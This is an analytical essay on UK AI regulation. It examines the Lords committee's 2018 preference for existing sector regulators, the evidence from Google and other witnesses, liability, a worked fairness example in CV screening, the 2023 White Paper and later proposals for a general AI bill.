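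Google's written evidence dealt with data protection. As The Register reported, Google said the law let companies keep some information secret, and that weakening this protection would be "especially damaging for new entrants", because established companies could quickly copy their services. Google also compared algorithms to microwaves and cars, which people trust without knowing how they work. But drivers can ignore how their brakes work partly because the law makes manufacturers show that the brakes are safe before they sell the car, so the comparison helps Google less than it seems to. The law firm Bristows made a similar point to the Lords, saying that strict regulation of aviation had increased public trust in a risky activity.

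### The argument and its weak points

The case for regulating by sector has four premises:

1. AI is many technologies, not one.
2. The harm an AI system can do depends on how people use it.
3. Existing laws and regulators already cover those uses.
4. Early rules would slow innovation.

Wattenberg made the first two claims to MPs, in terms of algorithms, and a weaker version of the third. He said that many laws apply to AI but did not say that they are sufficient. Other witnesses made the stronger claim to the Lords and gave most of the warnings about innovation.

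Chris Reed, the professor of electronic commerce law, told the committee that a single regime for all AI would be "inappropriate and impossible". Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey added that companies might stop calling their products AI to avoid the rules. These are good arguments against identical rules for everything, but a general law can set different requirements for different uses. Data protection law covers every industry and still requires more of a hospital than of a florist with a mailing list. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also applies across sectors and imposes heavier duties for riskier uses.

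Much of the harm from AI depends on how people use it. The same face recognition software can unlock a phone or pick out a suspect, and a mistake matters far more in the second case. But some faults arise before anyone has chosen a use. If a developer trains a system on data that leaves out older people, every product built on that system may work badly for them, and a regulator that sees only one of those products may not find the cause.

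Several witnesses thought existing law was enough. The trade body techUK called the data protection framework "already sufficient". Bradley Love of The Alan Turing Institute pointed to laws on faulty products and malicious code, and the Law Society advised waiting to see whether there were "any genuine regulatory gaps". The committee also counted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, among these witnesses. Yet in its submission, EFF (2017) described many worries about big data and market power as extensions of "pre-existing and unsolved policy problems".

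On innovation, Joseph Reger of Fujitsu called AI "a competitive race" and said it did not need regulation. Kemp Little, a law firm, warned that detailed rules could be almost out of date by the time they came into force. Ocado thought lighter rules in China were "fuelling faster experimentation". The committee quotes no figures from them on the cost of regulation. Legal uncertainty can also slow innovation. Mike Lynch told the committee that unresolved questions of liability and insurance would be "a great hindrance" to the use of AI.

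### The three camps and paragraph 386

The committee sorted its witnesses into three groups: those who thought existing laws were sufficient, those who wanted immediate action, and those who wanted a cautious, staged approach. The law firm Baker McKenzie wanted the government to start with ethical frameworks that would support self-regulation. Sarah Morley and David Lawrence of Newcastle University saw "an urgent need" for policies and regulations. But few witnesses said clearly what a specific AI regulation should contain, which made it hard for the committee to recommend one.

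Witnesses also disagreed about whether AI needed its own regulator. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wanted an independent body to examine the technology. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Open Rights Group, another civil liberties group, thought a new regulator might overlap with many others and preferred to make the existing ones "AI informed". Witnesses from SAP, Sage and IBM also opposed a new regulator, so support for the existing system came from a civil liberties campaigner as well as from companies with something to gain from it.

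The committee concluded in paragraph 386 that blanket AI-specific regulation, "at this stage, would be inappropriate", and that existing regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. This matches what Wattenberg told MPs, but it does not show that Google influenced the committee, which credits similar arguments to techUK, academics, lawyers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

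The committee attached two conditions, and the case for relying on existing regulators is much weaker if either is not met. First, it wanted the new Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to identify any gaps in existing regulation. Second, it wanted advice from the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, to ensure that regulators were "adequately and sustainably resourced". Denham, the Information Commissioner, had told members that her office's work on the new data protection law felt "a little like changing a tyre on a moving car".

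### Who pays when AI causes harm

Liability law decides who must compensate people when something goes wrong. The committee does not cite Google on liability either (paragraphs 305 to 318). Views on liability did not simply follow views on regulation. Reger thought AI needed no regulation but wanted a new definition of liability "very soon". Mark Taylor of Dyson could not foresee any of the company's products falling outside existing law.

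Kemp Little explained that courts usually ask whether a person or company behaved reasonably, and whether it could have foreseen the harm. An injured person may struggle to prove either point if a system has picked up a fault from its data and nobody can trace how. Reed was confident that "the law will find somebody liable or not liable", since there is always a person using the technology. But he conceded that getting information from designers abroad could make a case "horribly expensive, slow, and very difficult". Karen Yeung, then a law professor at King's College London, objected that by the time a court found an answer, "somebody will have been harmed already".

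The committee asked for a review by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. In the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), ministers promised only that the new AI bodies would consider the concerns and "as appropriate, engage the Law Commission".

Parliament settled the question of liability for self-driving cars in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car crashes while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to find the fault in the software. This shows what sector-based law can do, but it required a new Act. The Law Commission did not take on a general review of product liability until 2025.

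### Three test cases

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software, such as a program that reads hospital scans, as a medical device. Sector-based regulation works best here because the MHRA already understands medicine and has legal powers to act against unsafe products and their manufacturers. A UK Parliament transcript shows that in January 2018 MPs questioned the MHRA's chief executive, Ian Hudson, on the same panel as Dominic King of DeepMind Health.

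The main regulatory gap comes after the product goes on sale. Software that reads scans well in one hospital may do worse with another hospital's machines or patients, and a system that keeps learning may eventually differ from the version that passed its assessment. It may also be unclear whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer is liable for a missed tumour. The Royal College of Radiologists told the Lords that people often described liability as a major obstacle to wider use.

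A CV-screening tool is used in recruitment, which no regulator oversees in the way the MHRA oversees medical devices. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and ICO (2017) told the Lords that automated processing of personal data "without appropriate checks" had been a privacy concern for many years. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act 2010. But a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, and will rarely have the information about other applicants that would reveal discrimination.

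Even with that information, people can disagree about what counts as fair. Wattenberg told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee about a system for predicting reoffending, where computer scientists had found it mathematically impossible to satisfy several intuitive standards of fairness at once. The same problem can arise in recruitment. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, and that 50 people in group A and 20 in group B are suitable. In both groups, the tool shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the unsuitable ones:

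| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suitable people shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 5 | 8 |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 89% | 67% |

The tool has the same error rates for both groups, but its shortlist is less reliable for group B. The reliability of the shortlist is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*), where *p* is the share of applicants who are suitable, and *s* and *e* are the shares of suitable and unsuitable applicants that the tool shortlists. When *p* differs between the groups, the employer can equalise reliability only by making the error rates unequal, unless the tool never shortlists an unsuitable person.

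This supports Wattenberg's view that the right rule depends on context, since an employer and a court may have good reasons to choose different standards. But somebody still has to choose the standard, and the Equality Act does not prescribe a formula. The test under the Act is whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether the employer can justify it. Without shared guidance, two employers could buy the same tool and judge its fairness by incompatible standards.

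Several regulators have a partial role in overseeing general-purpose chatbots. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. As passed, the Act covered some chatbots, such as those that search the web. The Information Commissioner's Office can act on misuse of personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority on unfair treatment of consumers. If a hospital or an employer uses a chatbot, the rules for that field may also apply.

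None of these bodies is generally responsible for how a company develops the underlying model, including what it tests before release. The AI Security Institute examines models but is not a regulator. In the answer on Gemini 2.5 Pro, carried by Parallel Parliament, the minister mentioned discussions with developers but no legal power. The premise that existing regulators cover the uses of AI fails most clearly here, because the developer makes important decisions before the model has any particular use.

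### The government's reply and the 2023 White Paper

The UK Government agreed with paragraph 386 in June 2018. It promised a ministerial working group to identify where regulation needed to adapt, a £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund and £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body. The fund was meant to help regulators support new technologies rather than to pay for more inspectors or investigations. The Government did not say whether it would seek the National Audit Office's advice.

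In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the government published a White Paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles:

- safety, security and robustness
- transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Regulators would at first have no new legal duty to follow the principles. The approach was close to the one the Lords committee had supported in 2018, but the committee's former chair, Lord Clement-Jones, criticised it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of UK AI regulation, quotes him describing the plan as "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators to follow ethical principles". He also called it "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". His criticism does not contradict paragraph 386, which applied only "at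 this stage" and asked the government to look for gaps, and by 2023 he thought he had found one.

The government announced another £10 million for regulators in February 2024. Three months later, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee judged the sum insufficient in its report *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), especially compared with the revenues of the leading AI developers. The Lords had also called for proper funding six years earlier, as a condition of relying on existing regulators.

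### Google's position since 2017

Google repeated its preference for existing law in a 30-page white paper in early 2019. According to ETCentric's *Google's AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws* (2019), the company argued that the downsides of AI were avoidable without more regulation "in the vast majority of instances". Google wrote that people and organisations should remain responsible for AI systems. It also suggested that governments consider safe harbours or liability caps in some sectors, where the fear of lawsuits might hold back useful products. A cap leaves any loss above the limit with the injured person or the public.

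In May 2020 Google asked the EU to rely on current laws and warned against a one-size-fits-all framework (Insurance Journal, 2020). Google accepted that it was "worth evaluating if there are gaps" for specific problems. Google's position is close to paragraph 386, including the condition about gaps. The EU nevertheless later passed the AI Act.

Google returned to the Commons on 22 February 2023, five weeks before the White Paper. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) lists Jen Gennai, Google's director of responsible innovation, beside witnesses from BT and Microsoft at a hearing on the governance of AI. In *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (September 2024), Google called for "risk-based and context-specific" rules under the heading "Pro-Innovation Regulatory Frameworks", which echoes the White Paper's title. Google commits itself to less here than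 it did in Wattenberg's answer, because rules that vary with risk and context could come from either sector regulators or a general AI law.

Google also gave evidence to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 24 March 2026 and sent a follow-up letter on 28 April, available from UK Parliament. The letter's writer described a team that builds Google's mission into "trusted, reliable products and features". That covers what the company does voluntarily, but not what the law should require of it.

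### Lord Holmes's call for a bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who sat on the 2017 committee, has become one of the main advocates of a general AI law. In November 2023 he introduced a private member's bill (one that does not come from the government) to create an AI Authority, which would coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in their responsibilities. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the general election. He reintroduced it in March 2025.

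On 4 June 2026 Holmes opened a Lords debate by calling for a "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI regulation Bill now", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He said innovators and investors needed it as well as citizens and consumers, which directly challenges the claim that rules slow innovation. His proposal differs from the blanket regulation that the committee rejected in 2018, because regulators could apply common principles differently in each sector. An authority that only coordinates regulators would help with CV screening, where responsibility is divided, but it would do less about the development of chatbots unless Parliament also gave some regulator power over the companies that build them.

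The government had promised something narrower in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation. It said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The UK still had no general AI law when Holmes spoke nearly two years later.
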